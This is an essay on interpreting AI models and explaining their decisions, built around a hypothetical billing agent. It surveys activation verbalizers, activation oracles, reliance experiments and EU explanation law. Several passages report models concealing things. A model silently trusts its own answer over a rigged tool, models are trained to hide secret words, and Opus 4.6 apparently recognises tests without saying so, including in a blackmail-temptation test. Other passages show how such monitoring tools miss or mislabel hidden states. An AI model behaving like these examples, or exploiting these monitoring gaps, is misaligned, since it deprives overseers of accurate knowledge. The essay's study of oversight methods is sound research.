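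### What the descriptions make up

The description used in the rabbit experiment also contained the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizers confabulate like this at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. They measured the rate on claims about the text the model had been reading, because anyone can check those, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and judge the claims.

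Broad claims were true more often than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly described the subject but also named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were similarly close to the topic but wrong in detail. A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

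For the billing agent, a confabulated intention would be much harder to catch than a confabulated date format, which could easily be found by searching the log. None of these measurements covers claims about intentions.

### Why identifying a state is not describing it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld make the main objection to these descriptions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They distinguish the part of a description that *identifies* an activation from the part that *characterises* what it does. In their example, a verbalizer describes a state as becoming active on apologetic words such as "sorry" and being used by the model to soften bad news. The mention of apologetic words may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be true, false or absent without affecting the score.

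Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor rebuild the activation.
2. For that, the description has to convey which activation it is.
3. A description can convey this while making a false claim about what the activation does.
4. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that the description is true.

Suppose the billing company has saved 1,000 activations from its agent's run, and only one comes from the moment when the agent noticed the old date format. Identifying that one takes about 10 bits of information, or ten yes-or-no answers, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The sentence "the agent is planning to hide the old date format from the maintainer" provides all 10 bits, because no other activation relates to date formats. But the sentence is false, because the agent was trying to protect the customer's records.

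The opening premise describes how the method works. The warm start and the style penalty add other pressures, but they favour text that resembles Opus's guesses about what a model would be thinking, which can be plausible but wrong.

Rebuilding an activation's thousands of numbers is harder than picking it out of 1,000 activations, and a description that supplied only 10 bits would usually score badly. If the activation encodes an intention, a true statement of that intention could improve the reconstruction. An experiment could measure how much it improves the score compared with a false statement in similar words.

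In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) experimented with an openly released autoencoder for a model with 7 billion weights. He took the verbalizer's descriptions of activations from 40 conversations and used another language model to make one claim in each description false. In one case, the rewrite changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations, and the test selected the version whose activation was closer to the real one.

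| Competitor to the original description | How often the original won |
|---|---|
| A description of a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320 comparisons) |
| The same description with one false claim | 60.2% |

The 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected by chance, so the preference for the original may not be real. The reconstructor also matched descriptions to the correct one of the 40 activations about as often with the versions that contained a false claim (94.9%) as with the originals (95.0%).

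The reconstructor's estimate already points about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token moves the estimate by only about 1.6 degrees, almost entirely sideways rather than towards or away from the true activation. A false claim therefore put the estimate just 0.06 degrees further off on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim intact put it 1.78 degrees further off. As a result, the score penalized harmless rewording about thirty times as much as falsehood.

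The study is a draft that covers one autoencoder, and the 60.2% comes from only 35 conversations. It also assumes that the original descriptions were true, although verbalizers confabulate. Where the rewriting replaced one false claim with another, the original should not have improved the reconstruction, which would pull the result towards 50%. Every altered claim was about the conversation rather than what the model was doing with it. But claims about the conversation should be the easy ones, and the experiment supports the objection's third premise fairly directly.

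### Checks outside the reconstruction score

The objection is about what the score can prove, so the best reply is to test the descriptions another way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in each of their case studies. In one, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which uses neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor, also showed that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result.

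Editing a description is another such test. Changing "reward" to "penalty" produced a falsifiable prediction about the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited word led the reconstructor to a different state, and that this state affected the answer, but they deny that this shows what the state is. It might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or an inclination towards certain answers, and all three could respond to the edit in the same way.

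That leaves less disagreement than the title of their paper suggests, because both sides treat a description as a hypothesis that someone still has to test. Šekrst and Geld would show this by putting supported content and untested hypotheses in separate fields. A record for the billing agent might list "old date format, nightly job" as supported by the reconstruction and "reason for dropping the fix" as an untested hypothesis. The maintainer could test it by changing the date format in a copy of the records and running the agent again.

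Šekrst and Geld point out that the auditing benchmark had a known answer only because researchers had planted it. For a hidden motive in a real product, there may be no known answer to test against, so the checks are weakest where they are most needed.

Checking whether a claim recurs across tokens is a weaker test than causal edits or an independent method. True claims about the text did recur more often, but neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it may well make the same error across them.

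Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give better evidence, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, that verbalizers respond to the activation itself and don't just produce likely text. They did arithmetic on activations, such as adding those for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man", then gave the result to the verbalizer. With activations taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions across four models named the word that completes the analogy, here "queen". They almost never named the subtracted word. No text had ever produced these combined activations, so the verbalizers could not have been recalling a familiar passage. However, the result concerns what an activation contains, and naming "queen" correctly doesn't show that a verbalizer would describe a plan correctly.

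### Putting questions to an activation

A verbalizer's description may leave out what the maintainer wants to know. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model hiding something?" Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2025, trained theirs on about a million constructed examples, each pairing saved activations with a desired answer. To ask a question, a researcher rescales the activations and adds them to the oracle's own internal state as it processes the prompt.

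The objection about reconstruction doesn't apply because the researchers supply the answers in training. But they can supply only answers they already know, mostly facts about the text or the instructions, and have to hope the oracle's skill extends to other questions. The question can also suggest its answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess yes. In the language-switching case, the verbalizer mentioned Russian without such prompting, so its output is better evidence.

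An oracle would still be useful if its confidence showed which of its answers were likely to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this with models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had to name the word from the models' activations alone. The researchers compared several measures of its confidence by how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. In the last three columns, 0.5 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect separation.

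| Oracle | Correct in its own words | Correct when choosing from 20 words | Separation: confidence it states | Separation: agreement among 20 attempts | Separation: choosing from 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

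The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether their answers were correct. Gemma-2-9B gave its confidence as 100% nearly every time but was right in about one case in five. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the same answer came back worked much better. Having the oracles choose from a list worked best, and it also produced many more correct answers, because oracles answering in their own words tended to write something generic such as "secret" or "password".

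A maintainer who could list the possible reasons for the dropped fix would therefore learn much more from an oracle. But one customer's date format would probably not be on the list. If the maintainer had thought of it, they could have searched the log for it without an oracle.

Training can also make an oracle miss information in activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that each had a secret word, expecting each oracle to specialize in its own model. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%.

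Probes could still read the missing word from the oracle's own internal state, and undoing the extra training in some of its middle layers partly restored its ability to name the word. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training but was never the answer to a question. The study used one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret.

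Natural language autoencoders might have a similar blind spot. If every activation in training contains the same element, the reconstructor can learn to add it each time, so mentioning it in the description doesn't improve the reconstruction. An agent's habitual caution could then be missing from every description, even if it was one of the reasons for dropping the fix. None of these studies tested for this.

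### Whether the answers reveal anything new

A description of an internal state can be accurate and still add nothing to what the maintainer could learn from the log. Many tests of these tools can't rule this out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five measures they used to track training. Denamganaï makes the more general point that reading activations as well as the transcript can help only with questions the transcript leaves open. A reader can already tell from the transcript, for example, whether a conversation was about trademarks or copyright.

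The secret-word game is a fairer test. Torrielli and colleagues took the activations while the model was reading a request such as "Hint me", before it had given any hints. The word appeared nowhere in the text, and an oracle without the activations could have been right at most one time in 20. All four oracles did better than that. Bersia and Gaintseva took activations from the model's replies, which sometimes included hints, so their oracles might have got some answers from those hints. But their ordinary oracle also did well on models whose replies revealed nothing.

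Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the same text to a model with a secret word and to the original model without one. They subtracted one activation from the other to remove the text's contribution, then had a verbalizer describe the difference. The verbalizer recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested. The most informative activations came from the text before the user's question, which was identical in every case.

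These are good demonstrations that activations contain facts missing from the text. But those facts came from training, whereas the billing agent read both of its facts in files and tool results, so they are already in the log. The log doesn't show which of its thousands of details the agent relied on.

Research on whether models notice they are being tested has the same structure. A careful reader can often tell from the prompt that a scenario is artificial, but not whether the model noticed. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal states suggested that it recognised a test on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, though it never said so in the destructive-action runs. Anthropic gives a figure below 1% for ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data. The rate tended to fall when researchers rewrote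 the test prompts to look more realistic.

Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same pattern without any belief about being tested. The researchers themselves use the percentages only to compare conditions. Asking the model afterwards would not show whether it had held that belief earlier, because it might realize it had been in a test only once it could see the whole conversation.

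### One activation from a five-hour run

A description covers one token and one layer, and the choice of each can determine what it contains. In the auditing benchmark, descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network included the idea of biased reward models. Descriptions from one trained two thirds of the way through included some of the model's odd habits but not the idea behind them. Oracles are just as sensitive. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy in the secret-word game was 6% with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through.

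Descriptions also depend on the choice of token. In a test that tempted Opus 4.6 to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test, but descriptions of its internal states at tokens next to those words didn't include the suspicion. A reason's absence from a description is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't have that reason.

Describing every token would avoid having to choose among them, but it would give the maintainer even more to read. If the billing agent's run came to a million tokens, the descriptions could total about 500 million, at up to 500 tokens each. Reading them nonstop at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume would take nearly three years. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens even for a computer.

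The maintainer could start with the activation at the moment the agent dropped the fix. It might contain both the date format and the nightly job, because a language model can draw on anything earlier in its context. It might equally contain only the conclusion that the fix was unsafe, with the reasons left in the activations of two tokens written hours apart. A description of this one activation doesn't show which earlier tokens shaped it or how the model combined them, and the method can't yet provide this, according to the paper that describes it.

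If the description does mention a date format, though, the maintainer can search the log for it to see where the agent found the format. A test run on a copy of the invoices will show whether that format was enough to make the fix dangerous. But if the nightly job is switched off during the test, the run will show no problem, and the maintainer might wrongly conclude that the verbalizer made up the danger.

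## What an incomplete summary is good for

The maintainer who asked about the billing fix might have a note from the agent, a few sentences translated from its activations, and a test on copied invoices. Together these leave out most of what happened in five hours. How much that matters depends on what the maintainer does next. They might trust the agent and leave the fix out, look for a mistake in its reasoning, answer a customer who objects to the decision, or try to recognise the next such case without help. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, and an explanation would have to provide something different for each of these purposes.

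### Deciding whether to go along

Researchers usually study reliance with a task in which an AI makes a recommendation, with or without an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. If the AI is better at the task than the person, any explanation that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores, even if they learn nothing from the explanation. A stricter standard is *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To meet it, people have to accept the good advice and reject at least some of the bad.

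Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, collected 29 results from such studies. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not reach complementary performance. In three more they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining five were successes, and Fok and Weld argue that in all five the explanation let people check the answer. In one, the AI judged whether a maze had a way out and drew the route. Anyone can follow a drawn route in seconds, even through a maze that would take minutes to solve. Most of the other explanations showed how much each input had counted, for example by highlighting the words that led the AI to call a review fake. The highlights describe how the AI reached its answer but don't show whether the answer is right.

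An AI that is wrong 90% of the time can still help people who can check its answers perfectly and without effort. In the paper's example, Avery and Blake sort pictures into 1,000 classes. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time, Blake 50%, and their AI 10%. Suppose the AI's explanations let both of them see with certainty when it is right. If they accept those answers and do the rest themselves, Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, and Blake's rises to 55%.

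The table of 29 results is weaker evidence than its neat pattern suggests, because Fok and Weld already knew how the studies had come out when they judged which explanations allowed checking. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, someone can look up the answer to a trivia question but not whether a defendant will reoffend. An experiment that changes only how hard it is to check an answer avoids both problems. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran several such experiments with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which covers five studies and 731 participants. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard, but made little difference when the maze was easy to solve without help.

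Broader and more recent studies also show that explanations often fail to help. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision-making tasks. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained a contradiction, both of which give a reader something to check. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*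 (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

This is mostly good news for the maintainer, because a test on one copied invoice can confirm the harm. The note suggesting this test doesn't need to be faithful, since Fok and Weld argue that for a single isolated decision, an explanation's checkability matters more than its faithfulness. If the nightly job damages the copy, releasing the fix would have been wrong, whatever actually made the agent drop it. A justification is enough for this use, as it is with certificates and debate, so the argument that no short account can be faithful doesn't apply here.

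Readers can't always check that a choice was the best one. In another of Fok and Weld's mazes, the AI has to pick the nearest of three exits. Drawing the route to its choice doesn't help much, because the reader can't see how far away the other exits are. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest routes to all three would solve this. It would help, but the reader would still have to trust that each route was the shortest. Similarly, the damaged invoice proves that releasing the fix as written was a bad idea, but not that dropping it was the best choice. Perhaps the agent could have converted that customer's old records first and then released the fix.

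### Looking for a mistake

An explanation can also help by exposing a bad reason. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark on the scan that lies outside the lung. A doctor who sees this has good grounds to ignore the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare because an AI often makes a bad decision for a credible reason and sometimes reaches the right answer for a bad one. In the second case, a reader who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer, and even a careful reader has to solve the problem from scratch.

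They illustrate the first reason with a film review that an AI wrongly labels as positive. The highlighted phrases praise the special effects and the theme. The reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and call the film terrible, but those sentences aren't highlighted. A reader who looks only at the highlights will find nothing wrong with them.

This is a general problem with summaries of mistaken decisions, because a decision-maker can't report what it overlooked. Suppose the billing agent had released the fix and left a note that read "all tests pass; I checked the invoices of 20 customers". The note could be completely faithful without mentioning the customer with the old date format, because that customer played no part in the decision.

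But the number 20 is useful to a maintainer who knows that the company has 21 customers. To help readers catch errors, a note should therefore include what the decision-maker looked at and where it stopped, as well as its reasons. Faithfulness matters more here than it did for checking a proposed harm, because if the agent had checked only three customers but written 20, the maintainer would search in the wrong place.

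*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes having qualified experts test the outputs of opaque models instead of explaining the models to users after the fact. It argues, almost by definition, that every explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. If a simple account of a model were known to be completely faithful, people would understand the model and it would no longer be a black box. The argument leaves out imperfect explanations for which someone has measured how often they are wrong and in what kinds of cases. The proposal fits the results on checking, though this is a position paper that reports no experiment. Routine testing would probably catch errors that happen every week, but an error that affects one customer's invoices could go unnoticed for years unless someone thought to test old records.

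### Contesting a decision

A person who contests a decision usually knows something the decision-maker doesn't. In Hayek's terms, she has knowledge of time and place, while the decision-maker has statistics. For example, she may know that she paid a bill recorded as unpaid. She can use this knowledge only if she finds out that the record counted against her.

European courts dealt with such a case in a dispute between a customer known as CK and the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment rated her credit standing as insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so the score alone could hardly explain the refusal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people in her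 position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to provide this, and another court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency had to do in practice.

The Court answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far changes in her data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that describing every step isn't enough either. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information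 to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the Court requires an explanation to be faithful but not complete. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story about how lenders generally think. The complete description in Suzuki and Wang's theorem would also fail the Court's test, because nobody could read it. The law therefore requires a partial summary, and the difficult part is choosing what to include.

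The Court's suggestion about different data helps with that choice, but it works best when each fact matters separately. Suppose a credit decision depends on 20 yes-or-no facts. There are 20 ways to change one fact, 190 ways to change two, and about a million possible combinations overall. If a customer's records contain two errors and either is enough for a refusal, she will conclude from a letter listing only single changes that no correction would have helped. Letting her ask about specific changes would be more useful, because she knows which two records are wrong and could get a single answer about correcting both.

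Short explanations also fail more often among the people who ask for them than among customers in general. Imagine a lender that makes 10,000 decisions a year and explains them all with one simple rule, which matches its model's real grounds in 9,900 cases. The other 100 customers get a reason that doesn't fit their situation, and 50 of them complain. Only 99 of the 9,900 do. The rule is then right for 99% of customers but wrong for 50 of the 149 who complain, or about a third. These numbers are invented, but the effect will occur whenever people are more likely to object to a reason that doesn't fit the facts.

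Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a newer European law, adds a second right. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, in areas such as employment, education and credit. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the "main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, not its developer, must provide the explanation. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right can also cover a loan officer's decision to follow a model's advice. A partial account is again enough, because the article requires only the "main elements", but it doesn't specify which elements are the main ones when several facts matter only in combination.

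It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that that summer's amending law kept this date and postponed only individual obligations and some categories of system. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules classifying the systems in question as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company could argue that no system falls under the article until then. For now, someone in CK's position would be safer relying on the GDPR.

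### Learning to make such decisions

A reader who wants to decide well next time needs something that applies to new situations. The best test of this so far used AlphaZero, a chess engine that learned only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

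They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations. AlphaZero examines many continuations of a position before it moves, so the researchers could compare the line it preferred with lines it considered worse. For each concept they looked for a direction v, using as few of the network's numbers as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and a worse one, so v points towards something that the preferred plan has more of. For some concepts the inequality ran the other way, because the plan was to avoid something.

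Most of the directions they found were of no use for teaching. For each one, the researchers chose a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished engine on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the directions. A second filter kept only those that patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. At these rates, about 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

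The grandmasters, who included current and former world champions, first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Each player had three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
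|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because the smallest standard error consistent with eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, is about 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

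All four players went through the teaching stage, so there is no untaught group to compare them with. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, from easier puzzles in the last round, or from having learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention the last possibility and call the study a proof of concept. The machine students did have a comparison group, which trained on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less than the students that trained on examples of one concept.

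The researchers didn't give the grandmasters a summary in words because they thought that describing the concepts would oversimplify them. One of their puzzles shows why. The grandmaster moved his bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which invites Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the black pawn now stands on h6. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed on h7. "Provoke a weakness before you develop" is a fair summary of the plan, and players have long known that advice, but they can't tell from it when a pawn on h6 justifies giving up the queen.

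The players seem to have learned some of this from about a dozen examples each, much as McDowell would expect of a judgment that has no complete set of rules. But they were among the best players in the world, and a beginner shown the same lines would probably learn very little. The result is therefore better evidence of what examples can do for readers who already have most of the skill than for absent readers in general.

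It may also be hard to put such concepts into existing chess language. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. Familiar concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. This doesn't prove that the deeper layers use concepts people lack, because storing the familiar ones may be less useful once the network's choice of move is almost fixed.

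The billing case is much easier to learn from. "Before you change how dates are written, find out what rewrites the old records" is a short rule that would help with many other programs. But it is a lesson about software, and only partly about the agent. To predict the agent's next decision, a maintainer needs something else, such as the self-explanations that helped predictors in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues.

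### Explanations that are false on purpose

Rudin objected that any explanation simpler than the black-box model it explains must be false somewhere. Some philosophers reply that this is no objection, because science relies on false simplifications. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, yet the law explains well why a sealed can bursts in a fire. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher argues that simplified explanations of AI models can provide understanding in the same way, by distorting details that make little difference so that people can see the important factors.

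Suppose the billing company summarises its agent's habits by saying that it withholds a fix only when a test fails. This was true of 999 of the last 1,000 fixes, but not of the one the maintainer asks about, which the agent withheld even though the tests passed. The summary is a good idealisation for someone who wants a general idea of what the agent does, but it is harmful to the maintainer because it suggests that the agent dropped a sound fix by accident, and the natural response would be to release it.

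Fleisher could fairly answer that this sentence is a bad idealisation of this case because it leaves out exactly what made the difference. But the maintainer can't tell that it does. An engineer knows roughly where the gas law stops working, for instance when a gas is close to turning into liquid, and which better equation to use there. The sentence about the agent comes with no such limits, and whoever wrote it may not have known there was an exception.

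Emily Sullivan takes up this problem in *SIDEs* (2024). She agrees that falsehood does not by itself make an explanation bad, and asks for a way to separate successful idealisations from deceptive ones. Using her framework, she finds that leading methods that rank inputs by importance or list changes that would alter the result fall short, and she suggests remedies. Defending a false explanation therefore takes more work, because each simplification needs a stated purpose and evidence about where it breaks down. Adding "as far as we know, and tested only on customers with the current date format" to the company's sentence would have lengthened it by a dozen or so words and warned the maintainer to be careful.

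### Trust without an explanation

Another view holds that people often don't need an explanation to be justified in trusting a result. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek defended this view for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), and Durán later extended it to machine learning. On this view, a scientist is justified in believing the output of a process that nobody can follow step by step if the process is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known results, agreement between different models, the program's history of successes and failures, and expert judgment.

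This position does better than the idealised summary in the billing case. If the agent has nearly always been right to drop a fix, the maintainer should leave this one out too, even without knowing the reason. Fok and Weld reach a similar conclusion about reliance: if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, they think it is appropriate for an uncertain person to follow the AI, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

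A good record is much weaker evidence about rare situations, however. If a system has handled 1,000 cases without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about three times in 1,000. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 cases without a failure. Even then, the record helps only if the new case resembles the old ones. The agent's long record of harmless releases was little evidence that releasing the fix would have been safe for the one customer with old invoices, because nearly all of that record came from customers without them.

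A track record also can't replace reasons that the reader has to act on. Knowing only the agent's record, the maintainer would leave the fix out but wouldn't know to convert the customer's dates or change the nightly job, so the original bug would remain. Learning that the agency was usually right would not have let CK contest her refusal.

### Learning about the world from a model

A model is reliable if it gets the right answers, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly reports how the model gets them. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an explanation doesn't necessarily tell us how the world works, however reliable the model and however faithful the explanation.

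The argument concerns three things: something in the world, a model that predicts it, and an explanation of the model. Researchers measure reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model reaches its answers in the same way the world produces the outcomes, so improving reliability or faithfulness can't answer that question.

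Suppose the billing company trains a model to predict which invoices customers will dispute. The model is always right, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on the old date format. Only one customer uses that format, and that customer disputes invoices because its deliveries arrive late. The company might wrongly conclude that the format confuses people. The explanation is true of the model but would mislead anyone who used it to reduce disputes. The company could test whether the format is the cause by sending the customer a few invoices with the new format and seeing whether the disputes stop, but it would then be relying on new evidence about the customer rather than on the model.

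Oh and Jin accept that such an explanation can suggest how something might work, if other evidence supports taking the suggestion seriously. They also agree with Durán that reliability is enough when people need only a prediction. They object to using the explanation to make claims about causes. That objection seems right, though how much it matters depends on how hard it is to get the outside evidence. A biologist may need years of experiments to find out whether a pattern in a model reflects a real mechanism, while a chess player can check a claimed mate against the rules in a minute.

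The maintainer is closer to the chess player. A faithful summary would show only that the agent dropped the fix because it believed the nightly job would corrupt an old-format invoice. Even a reliable agent may hold a false belief, and its decision to drop a fix may be right even if its reason is wrong. The test on a copied invoice would show whether the belief was true.
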